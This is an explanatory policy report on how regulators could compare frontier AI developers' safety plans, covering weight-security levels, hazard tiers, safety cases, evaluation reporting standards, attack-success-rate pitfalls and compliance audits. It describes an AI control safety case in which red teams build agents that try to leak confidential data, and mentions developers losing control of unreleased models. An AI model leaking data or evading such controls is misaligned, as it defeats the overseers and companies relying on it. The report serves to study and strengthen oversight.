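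The EU Code of Practice uses the second design in its security rules. An appendix lists measures grouped by objective. To protect unreleased weights, for example, developers keep a register of every device that holds a copy, encrypt the copies, and restrict who can access them. A signatory may depart from many of these measures, for instance because its computer systems work differently, but must then adopt an alternative that achieves the same objective.

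A reviewer can apply this quickly where the developer has followed the list. For each missing measure, the reviewer looks for the replacement and asks whether it meets the objective. Suppose a developer lets employees work with its model weights only through a narrow software interface. It might argue that it can therefore skip some of the monitoring on their laptops. The reviewer would have to check that the interface is the only route to the weights.

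The AI Act treats the Code as a whole in much the same way, since developers that do not sign it must show the Commission that they have adequate means of their own. The Code's preamble adds that if a developer achieves equal or better safety by a more efficient method, others should consider adopting that method. The list can therefore improve as developers find better methods, if somebody checks their claims.

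The Code's principle of proportionality also lets developers give less detail where the risk is lower and reuse assessments that are still appropriate. Smaller companies can comply in simpler ways. Developers can do less testing for a model that is similar to, and at least as safe as, a model that has already been fully assessed.

The security rules exempt any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible, because a thief would gain little from stealing it. But the exemption covers more models whenever somebody releases a stronger open model, and it depends on what counts as "less capable". A model may be worse than an open one at mathematics but better at finding security flaws, and a reviewer who accepted a single overall score could exempt it even though it was well worth stealing.

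### Hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal that is hosted by the Washington Sun and names no sponsor, would have the government sort AI models by how dangerous they are. It argues that AI has "no common measuring stick", so each company decides for itself which models are dangerous and how much protection they need.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would set the levels with the Department of Energy's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would require its own safeguards. The agencies would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months. Federal examiners working inside the companies would then check that each model's safeguards matched its level.

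The proposal borrows from two existing systems. The Department of Energy categorizes nuclear facilities by the harm that a release of their radioactive material could do without safeguards. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention describes four biosafety levels for laboratories. At the highest level, staff work with microbes that are often fatal, using sealed cabinets or wearing air-supplied suits.

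Six months is a short time to do the same for AI. Nuclear inspectors can measure how much plutonium a building holds, and a laboratory usually knows which microbe it is handling. An AI model's abilities are harder to establish, and they can grow after release when somebody connects the model to better tools. In Tech Policy Press' *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, a critic of Anthropic's early safety levels raised the related problem of getting different observers to measure and interpret the same indicators consistently.

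METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample plan for a hypothetical developer, shows what the levels might look like in practice.

| Danger | A model reaches the level if it can... | Safeguards include... |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours | Strong weight security before development; identity checks and monitoring before release |
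| Biological and chemical weapons | Match the test scores of models whose developers have already taken special precautions | As above, plus thousands of hours of attacks without finding a universal jailbreak |
| Automated AI research | Complete, half the time, projects that take experts eight hours, or more than double researchers' speed | Strong weight security; limits on the model inside the company; a safety case with outside approval |

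METR warns that these safeguards may not be sufficient, and leaves developers free to choose others. A regulator that adopted such a table would make it binding. The reviewer would then assign a model to a level and check for the matching safeguards. Developers with models at the same level would need the same safeguards, which makes this design the easiest of the four to use for comparisons.

A weak developer would try to get its model placed at a lower level. Suppose a model solves 30% of the eight-hour hacking challenges with one attempt at each, which is below the 50% line. If it has an independent 30% chance on every attempt, three attempts raise its success rate to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, which is above the line. The scale therefore has to specify the number of attempts as well as the score.

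The regulator also has to keep adding levels. GPT-6 Astra, which met OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, would presumably be well above METR's level for cyberattacks. If the scale stopped at METR's level, it would require the same safeguards for Astra as for a much less capable model. One way to avoid this is the Code's rule that developers must define at least one tier beyond their models' current abilities.

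Hazard levels can also determine who has to approve a model. An October 2023 scheme from the Future of Life Institute (2023) put models trained with 10²⁶ operations, the figure that the American states now use to define a frontier model, in its third level. At that level, a national authority would have to approve the developer's safety plan in advance, and authorities would also have to approve a quantitative limit on the risk of major harm. These requirements are far stricter than any state law's.

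### Safety cases with a common structure

In a safety case, the developer argues that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use and supports each step with evidence. A regulator can set the structure of the argument and let the developer choose the content. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides such a structure for a developer arguing that its model is not capable enough to cause serious harm through cyberattacks.

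The template starts with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk in its intended use. The developer lists the ways an attacker might use the model and chooses test tasks to represent each one. It then argues that the model fails those tasks and that the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities. A reviewer can challenge any step, for example by arguing that the list of attacks is incomplete or that the tasks are harder than what a real attacker would need to do.

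Astra has made this template less useful for the most capable models, since a developer cannot argue that a model is incapable of something it has been seen to do. The developer needs an argument about safeguards instead. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak et al., 2025) outlines such an argument for an AI agent that might try to leak confidential data from the company using it. A red team builds versions of the agent that try to leak data, and the developer measures how often its defences stop them.

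The argument then depends on three claims: that the red team drew out the agent's full ability to leak data, that the defences work at least as well in real use as in the test, and that the developer is cautious when extrapolating from the test results. If two developers use this structure, a reviewer can compare their evidence for each claim. For example, one might have used five testers for two weeks and the other twenty testers for three months. The reviewer still could not calculate which system was safer, but could see which developer had tested its defences harder.

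Some developers' plans already call for safety cases. The Future of Life Institute (2025) noted that Google DeepMind's plan includes a safety case review before release. But a developer that designs its own structure can omit a claim it cannot support, and a reviewer may not notice the omission, whereas a template makes it visible.

### Three ways to require protection of model weights

For example, a regulator could write a requirement for protecting model weights as a list of controls, as a class of attacker that the developer's defenses must withstand, or as a mixture of both.

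In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommended that NIST or the Frontier Model Forum agree on the most important categories of activity and write a detailed catalogue of controls for each. For model weights, the catalogue might include encryption, login with a physical key, a register of copies and background checks on staff.

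By inspecting settings, access records and contracts, the reviewer can quickly tell which controls each developer has. This is a weaker measure of how well the weights are protected. Suppose two developers both restrict access to authorised staff, but one has authorised 40 people and the other 600. Both pass unless the list of required controls also limits the number. A developer can also install every control but run them badly, with alerts that nobody reads or a help desk that resets a stolen login over the phone.

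**A class of attacker.** RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels by the attacks that a developer could probably withstand.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person for several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals for several months, $1 million |
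| 4 | Leading state hacking group, in a standard operation | 100 people for a year, $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people for years, $1 billion |

A level defined this way can stay relevant as technology changes. If AI lets a person with $10,000 carry out attacks that used to require a criminal syndicate, a developer needs stronger controls to stay at level 2. A list of controls would not change until somebody updated it. Google DeepMind's plan names RAND levels without specifying the measures for reaching them. According to the Future of Life Institute, this is because the company expects the measures to change substantially.

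The reviewer inspects the developer's analysis of possible attacks and the results of simulated ones. Two developers that both claim level 3 are at least claiming the same thing, but checking the claim with a realistic test might take ten professionals four months, or about three person-years. A test at level 4 would take a hundred person-years, so any claim to have reached that level has to rest mainly on analysis.

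A developer with weak security could hire a mediocre team to test it and report that the team failed to get in. It could also leave difficult attackers out of its definition of whom the security must stop. In May 2025, shortly before Anthropic first applied its "ASL-3" protections, it changed its policy so that the protections no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic published the change, and few companies could stop a determined employee with the right access. But a reader who knew only that Anthropic protected its model weights against insiders would have overestimated the protection.

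The Code combines a fixed minimum with the developer's own methods. Each signatory states which attackers it means to withstand. These must include at least insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. The signatory then adopts the listed measures or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. The reviewer inspects the stated goal, the controls, the reasons for any departures from the listed measures, and the results of security tests. The reviewer can compare two developers' listed controls directly, but comparing alternatives requires judgement.

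A regulator could add a measurable result to this mixture. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up two bytes, so that the weights fill two terabytes. The regulator might require that copying them out over the network take at least 30 days, which would give the developer time to notice. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the developer would have to limit outgoing data to:

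2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 2,600,000 seconds ≈ 770,000 bytes per second

Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data in 2025, so the idea is practical. But an attacker who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, would need only about a week to send them out. The limit also wouldn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk. A developer that offered it as a substitute for checks on staff would be meeting a different objective from the one those checks serve, and a reviewer who looked only at the 30-day figure might not notice.

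The mixture therefore leaves two main loopholes for a weak developer. Such a developer can choose to defend against only the weakest attackers allowed, and it can offer alternatives that the reviewer cannot test. A regulator can close the first loophole by specifying which class of attacker developers must defend against at each hazard level. METR's example plan does this by calling for RAND level 3 before a developer builds a model that reaches any of the levels in the plan's table. Closing the second depends on the reviewer's expertise.

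### Principles first, rules later

How much a regulator should specify also depends on when it acts. In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues compare broad principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a duty to test for dangerous capabilities using a set procedure. Specific rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better to change, but companies are less sure what they require, and regulators have to work harder to enforce them.

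They recommend starting with principles, closely supervising how developers apply them, and urgently building up the regulator's expertise. The requirements should probably become more specific over time, and some could do so sooner than others. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, that many safety practices are still immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them.

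Events have mostly supported the assumptions about risk and practice. Anthropic's policy went through five versions between February and July 2026, which suggests that detailed rules from 2024 would have needed frequent revision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, still found no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control or even dangerous cyber and weapons capabilities. Security for model weights is more mature, so the Code is quite specific about it.

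However, governments have not followed the recommended sequence. The American states require developers to describe and publish their practices, and New York removed the one broad principle in its law, the duty to be reasonable, before the law took effect. Europe has both principles and a detailed Code, but it began enforcement with a small team.

According to ARI, the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria", which leaves developers with neither principles nor rules to consult. They face the uncertainty that Schuett and colleagues associate with principles, but outsiders learn nothing that could later become a rule.

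Congress was still debating principles in late 2026. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were considering a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's plan and safeguards are adequate if they achieve "acceptable levels" of risk mitigation, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Officials or assessors would have to decide case by case what these broad principles require. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed defining harms and acceptable risks first among the gaps in regulation.

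The assumption about developers is more controversial. In September 2026, a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote to the Senate that the government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards (ARI 2026). The coalition cited that summer's incidents and said companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

This is a strong argument against letting companies decide whether their own safeguards are good enough, but a weaker one against letting them design the safeguards, since companies may know most about their models even when they have little incentive to act on that knowledge. Schuett and colleagues ask for close supervision for this reason. Without it, the regulator does not learn which practices work, and the principles never develop into rules. The case for starting with principles therefore depends heavily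 on hiring, the part of the advice governments have been slowest to follow.

### Whether regulators can judge equivalence

A rule that names specific safety measures but lets developers substitute alternatives works only if the regulator can tell good alternatives from bad ones. New Zealand's councils and private certifiers could not do this for new building methods. An AI regulator might accept a poor alternative because it could not explain what was wrong with it, or reject a good one to avoid being blamed if it failed.

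Mixed designs reduce how much regulators have to judge. If each of ten developers departs from three measures on a list of 40, the regulator has to judge 30 claims of equivalence. If every developer designed its own protections from scratch, the regulator would have to judge all 400 protections. The regulator can also put the burden of proof on the developer, as ARI does by halting work while a safeguard is in dispute. Once the regulator has accepted an alternative, other developers can use it without a new argument, although the regulator may have to keep some details of security measures secret.

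These replies are fairly convincing for weight security, where the objective is narrow and testers can attack the system. They are less convincing for loss of control, because nobody can show that an alternative works as well as the listed measure when the listed measure's effectiveness is unknown. A regulator could then require both, or allow an alternative only in addition to the listed measure until there is better evidence. Developers would lose some freedom, but the regulator would avoid making a decision it could not defend.

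The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the federal framework it examined would override state laws quickly, while the evaluation methods and certified assessors the framework relied on would take years to develop. For a time, there would be no working rules at either level. The Institute also notes that a federal body would develop the methods together with the firms it was going to evaluate. ARI's blueprint avoids much of this gap in rules because a federal rule would replace a state requirement only if it covered the same conduct and was at least as protective, though someone would also have to judge whether it met those conditions.

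### Safety cases and the Nimrod disaster

On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005 that should have identified the danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. He called the actual one "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the work as documenting what they already believed. They judged the relevant fire hazard improbable. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, did not check the work properly.

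AI developers could easily repeat this mistake. A company that has spent a great deal on a model wants to release it, so its staff may look for evidence that the release is safe instead of reasons why it might not be. They would also have less experience to draw on than the Nimrod's engineers, who could consult decades of flight records. A frontier model may be only weeks old when its developer has to argue that it is safe. A reviewer may then be too impressed by a long document full of diagrams.

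Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, proportionate to the risk, and written by the people who operate the aircraft. He suggested calling them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong. For AI, a regulator could ask developers to include the strongest evidence against their own conclusion, and give an outside team time and access to attack the argument. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are an early version of this, although Anthropic agreed to them voluntarily.

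A fixed minimum would help as well. When BAE Systems presented the Nimrod safety case as complete, it had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", and it did not tell its customer. A rule against accepting any safety case with unresolved hazards would have been enough to send it back, and a reviewer could have applied that rule by counting the hazards, without understanding aircraft fuel systems.

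## Making test results comparable between developers

Required results, hazard levels and safety cases all rely on tests of a model or its safeguards. To apply any of them equally, a regulator needs to know whether a score of 20% at one company means the same as 20% at another. Often it doesn't, because each company decides how to run and score its own tests.

Suppose two developers have equally capable models and give them the same hacking challenges. Each model has a 20% chance of solving any challenge in a single attempt. One developer allows one attempt per challenge and reports a success rate of 20%. The other allows ten and counts a challenge as solved if any attempt works. If the attempts are independent, it will report:

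1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Both figures are correct, but the attacker determines which better describes the danger. A hacker can often see at once whether an attack has worked and can keep trying, so the 89% figure is more relevant. Someone following a model's instructions for making a toxin might discover a mistake only after wasting a batch of materials, so the single-attempt figure may be more relevant.

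A reviewer who knows the number of attempts still can't always convert one figure into the other, because the calculation assumes that every challenge is equally hard for the model. A model that always solved a fifth of the challenges and never solved the rest would also succeed in 20% of single attempts, but its success rate would still be 20% after ten attempts. The ten-attempt rate could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 89%, and the reviewer would need the results for each challenge to calculate it.

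### What can differ between two tests

Developers need to report at least eight conditions before anyone can compare their results.

| Condition | How two developers might differ |
|---|---|
| Model version | One tests an early version, the other the version it releases |
| Safeguards | One leaves its filters and refusal training in place, the other removes them |
| Elicitation | One spends a day on prompts, the other spends weeks and trains the model for the task |
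| Attempts | One reports the average attempt, the other the best |
| Tools | One lets the model search the web and run code, the other doesn't |
| Scoring | One uses multiple-choice questions, the other has experts mark written answers |
| Human comparison | One compares the model with undergraduates, the other with specialists |
| Uncertainty | One asks 100 questions once, the other asks 1,000 several times |

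Safeguards often confuse test results, because a model that refuses to answer gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer. A developer should test its model without safeguards to show that it lacks a dangerous ability, and with them to show that the safeguards work.

The fewer questions a test has, the larger the gap between two models' scores must be to show a real difference. Suppose one model scores 50% and another 40% on a test with 100 questions. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 40% to 60% and from about 30% to 50%, so the gap might well be due to chance. With 1,000 questions, each interval would extend only about three points either way, and the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

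### The STREAM reporting standard

STREAM ("A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports") is the most detailed attempt to standardise this information. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The first version covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological dangers. It has 28 criteria in six groups, though some are alternatives and no single test has to meet all of them.

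| Group | Criteria | What the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | 3 | The ability tested and the danger it relates to; which scores would show that the ability is present or absent; a sample question and answer |
| Test and scoring | 9 | Number of questions; answer format; who wrote the answer key and how they checked it; for human graders, their qualifications, method and agreement; for an AI grader, the model, its method and any check against other graders |
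| Elicitation | 3 | Model version; active safeguards and attempts to get round them; prompts, tools and limits on time or computing |
| Results | 3 | Average or best score; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Comparison | 5 | The people who took the test, their scores and how testers drew out their best work; or the reason for having no human comparison, and what replaces it |
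| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and the evidence for it; results that would have changed it; a forecast for future models; time allowed to study the results before release; notable disagreements |

A developer gets half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting the whole criterion. For example, reporting a confidence interval earns half a point, and adding the number of runs earns the other half. The information has to be in the model report itself, so human scores that appear only in the paper that introduced the test earn no credit.

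Two of the standard's invented examples show how much test conditions can matter. In one, a model scores 47% under standard conditions but 64% when testers give it better supporting software and more computing power, and count the best of five attempts. In the other, the developer treats any score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks the ability. With that threshold, the developer would rule out the danger under the first set of conditions but not the second.

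McCaslin and colleagues also recommend testing a model both with and without safeguards, because it does not always score higher without them. In one OpenAI report, the version with safeguards did better on two tests, perhaps because the training that removed the other version's refusals had also damaged its abilities.

STREAM assesses how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer could satisfy every criterion while using a poor test, as long as it disclosed enough for readers to see the problem. A regulator could sensibly refuse to consider results that fall short of the standard, but shouldn't treat a high STREAM score as a sign that a model is safe.

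### Three model reports against the standard

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had worked on the standard. They chose reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed then available, and the developers had written them before STREAM existed.

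At least one report met the minimum for 16 of the 23 criteria that the researchers counted. But no developer met nearly that many for any single test. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 applicable criteria and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. None of the three published a sample question, gave a full account of its elicitation or said which results would have changed its conclusions.

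All three developers used versions of the same virology test, which measures how well a model finds faults in laboratory work. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, and the other two did the opposite. OpenAI used an easier format with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires picking every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

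The easier format hid a real improvement, possibly because both models had reached the highest score it could usefully measure. It could also mislead anyone comparing companies. A rival that reported 44% in the harder format would have looked much weaker than o3 at 59% in the easier one, even though the two models performed equally well.

Comparisons with humans can mislead in the same way. Google DeepMind had compared Gemini only with its own earlier models, so Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. However, as the researchers acknowledge, the experts took a harder format of the virology test than Gemini did, so that comparison favors Gemini.

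### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Tests of safeguards usually produce an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which testers get a harmful answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of these rates do not support the conclusions researchers draw from them. A comparison is meaningful only if both rates accurately estimate the same kind of quantity.

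One of the studies examined failed the first condition. It reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival method, but it had generated 392 answers to each request with its own method and selected the most promising, while generating only one with the rival. A request that succeeds in 1% of single attempts will succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts about 98% of the time, so the study did not show that its method was better.

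Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the study under several settings. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% in most of them, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts varied widely. As with the hacking challenges, the average did not show how success was spread across the requests.

Rates can fail the second condition because the requests are not actually harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 requests designed to break AI companies' usage policies. Models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack. But the set included questions that no reasonable reading of the policies would forbid, such as how adult websites' paid subscriptions work. A developer could get a poor safety score on this set because its model gave ordinary answers to such questions.

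The judge can also introduce errors. Testers often use an AI model to decide whether an answer is harmful, and it makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some successful attacks and counts some failed ones as successes:

Measured rate = true rate × share of successes caught + (1 − true rate) × share of failures wrongly counted

In an example from the paper, attacks on two systems truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates still come out at 46% and 60%. Error rates like these would produce that result:

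| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Successes the judge catches | 76% | 90% |
| Failures it wrongly counts | 16% | 30% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models.

Judges' errors matter most when a filter is very good. Suppose a filter lets through 1 harmful request in 10,000, the limit in the earlier worked example, and the judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successful. The measured rate will be about 1%, a hundred times the true rate. A filter ten times worse will have a measured rate of about 1.1%, so the test will barely distinguish the two. Experts could correct this by checking every answer the judge flags, but they would not find the harmful answers it missed.

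Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what they are measuring, check that the quantities are comparable, confirm that the requests are harmful, and report the judge's errors separately for each system. They found that reviewers often can't correct a bad comparison afterwards unless the testers kept detailed logs. A common baseline could therefore require developers to store the result of every attempt, so that a reviewer could recalculate the rates the same way for each developer. Testers who only want to find weaknesses don't need this, since a single successful attack proves a weakness exists.

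### The OECD questionnaire

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much looser reporting scheme for the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of voluntary commitments that the G7 began in 2023. The scheme's first version had 39 questions in seven sections, covering risk assessment, security, transparency, governance, labelling of AI content, safety research and benefits to society (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, 2026). The OECD checked that organisations had answered every question and that their links worked, but did not verify the substance of the answers, according to Inside Global Tech's *OECD Launches Voluntary Reporting Framework on AI Risk Management Practices* (2025).

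By late November 2025, 24 organisations had submitted reports of between 9 and 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, one focused on specific models, and ten did some of both. Many did not clearly separate current practices from planned ones. The reports described testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores. Bogen and colleagues blame this partly on the questions, many of which asked whether an organisation did something without asking for details.

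Flexibility attracted a wide range of organisations, from AI developers to telephone companies and tiny consultancies, and several found that writing a report improved coordination between their teams. Participants strongly objected to ranking, according to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, because it could penalise honesty and discourage participation. That concern is reasonable for a voluntary scheme, but a regulator comparing safety plans has to distinguish strong practices from weak ones, and the first round of reports provided little information for doing so.

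In May, the OECD (2026) launched a more structured version of its questionnaire, with separate questions for model developers, companies that build applications and companies that use them. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere. The separate questions should make developers' answers easier to compare, but the announced changes do not require numerical test results.

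### Limiting claims to what others can check

A developer may report every test condition but withhold the questions, the scoring rules or the model, so others cannot repeat the test. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Authors would list each safety claim and state which version of the model they tested, in what setting, with which safeguards and with what uncertainty. The strength of each claim would depend on who could examine the evidence.

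| Who can examine the evidence | What the authors may claim |
|---|---|
| Anyone | Whatever the evidence supports |
| A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong conclusion with qualifications |
| Nobody outside | Background only, and not that a model is below a danger threshold or safe to release |

The proposal would affect few of the claims that matter for safety plans, because developers usually make those claims in their own model reports. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies still want the legitimacy of peer review. That may be true of their research papers, but OpenAI does not need a conference's approval to release a model. The confidential panel would also start with at most five papers per conference.

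The rule could work well outside a conference. A regulator could accept secret evidence as background but not as the only support for a developer's claim that a model is below a capability threshold. Developers would then have a reason to find a trusted outsider to examine their most sensitive tests, because otherwise they would have to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

### Government tests as a common yardstick

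A government institute can avoid many of these problems by testing every developer's model itself, with the same tasks, tools, number of attempts and judge. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, does some of this work. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Microsoft also has an agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute, according to its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

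The United States is also developing shared tests. In July 2026, NIST unveiled a platform that will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data, as Kelley reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). In October, the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. It was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the government's testing centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

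Eliciting a model's full capabilities remains difficult even when a single tester evaluates every model. Supporting software that suits one company's model may hold back another's, so identical conditions can underrate some models. If the testers adapt their methods to each model, the results depend partly on how much effort they put in. An institute could report two scores, one under identical conditions and one after its staff had spent the same number of hours trying to get the best results from each model. It would also have to record which developers had removed their models' safeguards, because a model that still refused some questions would appear less capable.

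Outsiders can use a common testing standard only if it is public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them. Officials may be able to compare developers by the same standard, but the public cannot tell whether they do, or what result would count as dangerous.

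### Keeping a shared test useful

If a fixed test becomes public, developers may train their models on its questions, deliberately or by accident. A high score may then show only that a model has seen the answers. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 index of company transparency which found that no major developer adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests. NIST's exclusive data is one remedy. Another is to publish a single sample question, which Reed and colleagues consider much less risky than publishing the whole test. But each time a developer runs a private test, the questions become more exposed, so it would be better for an institute to run the test itself and regularly replace some of the questions.

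Tests also stop distinguishing between models once the models score near the maximum, as seems to have happened with o1 and o3 on the easier virology format. A harder test can tell them apart, but its scores are not comparable with earlier ones. SecureBio handled this by running both the old and the new model on the harder version. An institute could do the same whenever it changed a test, provided that developers kept their older models available. STREAM's request for forecasts would also help, because a forecast that a developer's next model will score near the maximum would show in advance that the test needs replacing.

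Some test questions and answers are too dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues suggest removing details such as the name of a pathogen while leaving enough of a sample question to show how difficult it is. If a developer has to withhold more, they suggest that it give the details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the model report.

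A year before STREAM, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues proposed in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) that developers send different information to different recipients. Only governments would receive commercially sensitive details about how a developer trains its models. Governments, independent experts and other developers would all receive evidence of dangerous abilities and descriptions of safeguards, but a developer would receive this information only if it contributed its own. Developers could then compare their results without publishing them.

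Most of the information needed for a fair comparison is much less sensitive than the test questions. An attacker gains little from knowing that testers asked 200 questions, allowed ten attempts at each and used a judge that was wrong 3% of the time. A regulator could require developers to publish these conditions alongside their scores, while letting them withhold the questions and any methods for getting past safeguards.

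## Checking that a developer follows its plan

Comparable test results show what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, but not whether the developer ran the tests it promised in its plan, ran them on time, or acted on the results. Most of the evidence for that is in emails, meeting minutes and system logs that outsiders never see.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) explains how an outsider could check whether a developer follows its own safety plan. The paper focuses on reviews that companies commission voluntarily. These reviews do not assess whether the plan itself is adequate.

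### The steps of a compliance review

The company first chooses a reviewer, but no single kind of firm has all the necessary skills. The four largest accounting firms know how to run compliance reviews and protect confidential information, but they know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but had never done a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues wrote their paper. Law firms are good at interviewing staff, and legal privilege can keep their findings confidential, which benefits the company more than the public. Homewood and colleagues suggest combining these firms, for example by having an accounting firm subcontract to an evaluation firm. This costs more, and if the review misses something, it may be unclear which firm was responsible.

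The reviewer then has to establish which version of the plan applied on each date. Homewood and colleagues do not discuss this step, but it can determine whether the reviewer finds a breach. Suppose a plan requires tests for dangerous abilities every three months. The developer tests its model on 1 February, changes the interval to six months on 1 June, and tests again on 1 July. Under the old version, the second round was due by 1 May, so the developer had been in breach for a month when it changed the rule. A reviewer who read only the current plan would find nothing wrong with the five-month gap. For a company that revises its plan as often as Anthropic does, the reviewer would need a dated list of versions.

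The next step is to choose which information to use. The paper sorts information into four kinds, and the table applies them to a hypothetical promise that a named officer will approve every change to a model's filters.

| Kind of information | Examples | What the reviewer could learn about the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, public reports | The officer exists and has this duty |
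| Procedural | Written procedures, approval emails, internal reports | A procedure exists, and there are approvals on file |
| Operational | Staff interviews, internal messages, watching people work | Engineers wait for approval, or seek it afterwards |
| Technical | System logs, monitoring tools, the reviewer's own tests | When each change took effect, and whether any lacks an approval |

Each further kind makes the findings more reliable, but also takes more staff time and exposes more secrets, which can be misused. In a case the paper cites, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a faulty setting during a security compliance review and later used it to access data stored by the bank Capital One.

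A reviewer can turn this information into a verdict in three ways. The first is to grade each promise as it stands, which is inexpensive and easy for outsiders to follow but leaves a lot to interpretation. The second is to have the company translate its promises into controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. The paper's sample controls for keeping a safety case accurate after release include two named people who monitor it, a quarterly review of the threat model and a meeting after each release. The third is to grade how mature each process is on a five-level scale, from improvised to best in class. Homewood and colleagues think this probably goes further than a compliance review needs to, since compliance requires only one level.

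Reviewers who test controls usually check a sample of records, and a small sample can miss violations. If the developer changed its filters 50 times in a year and skipped the officer's approval five times, a reviewer who checked ten changes at random would have a 31% chance of seeing no violation. Checking 25 would reduce that to about 2.5%. A finding of no violations would therefore mean little unless the reviewer also reported how many records they checked.

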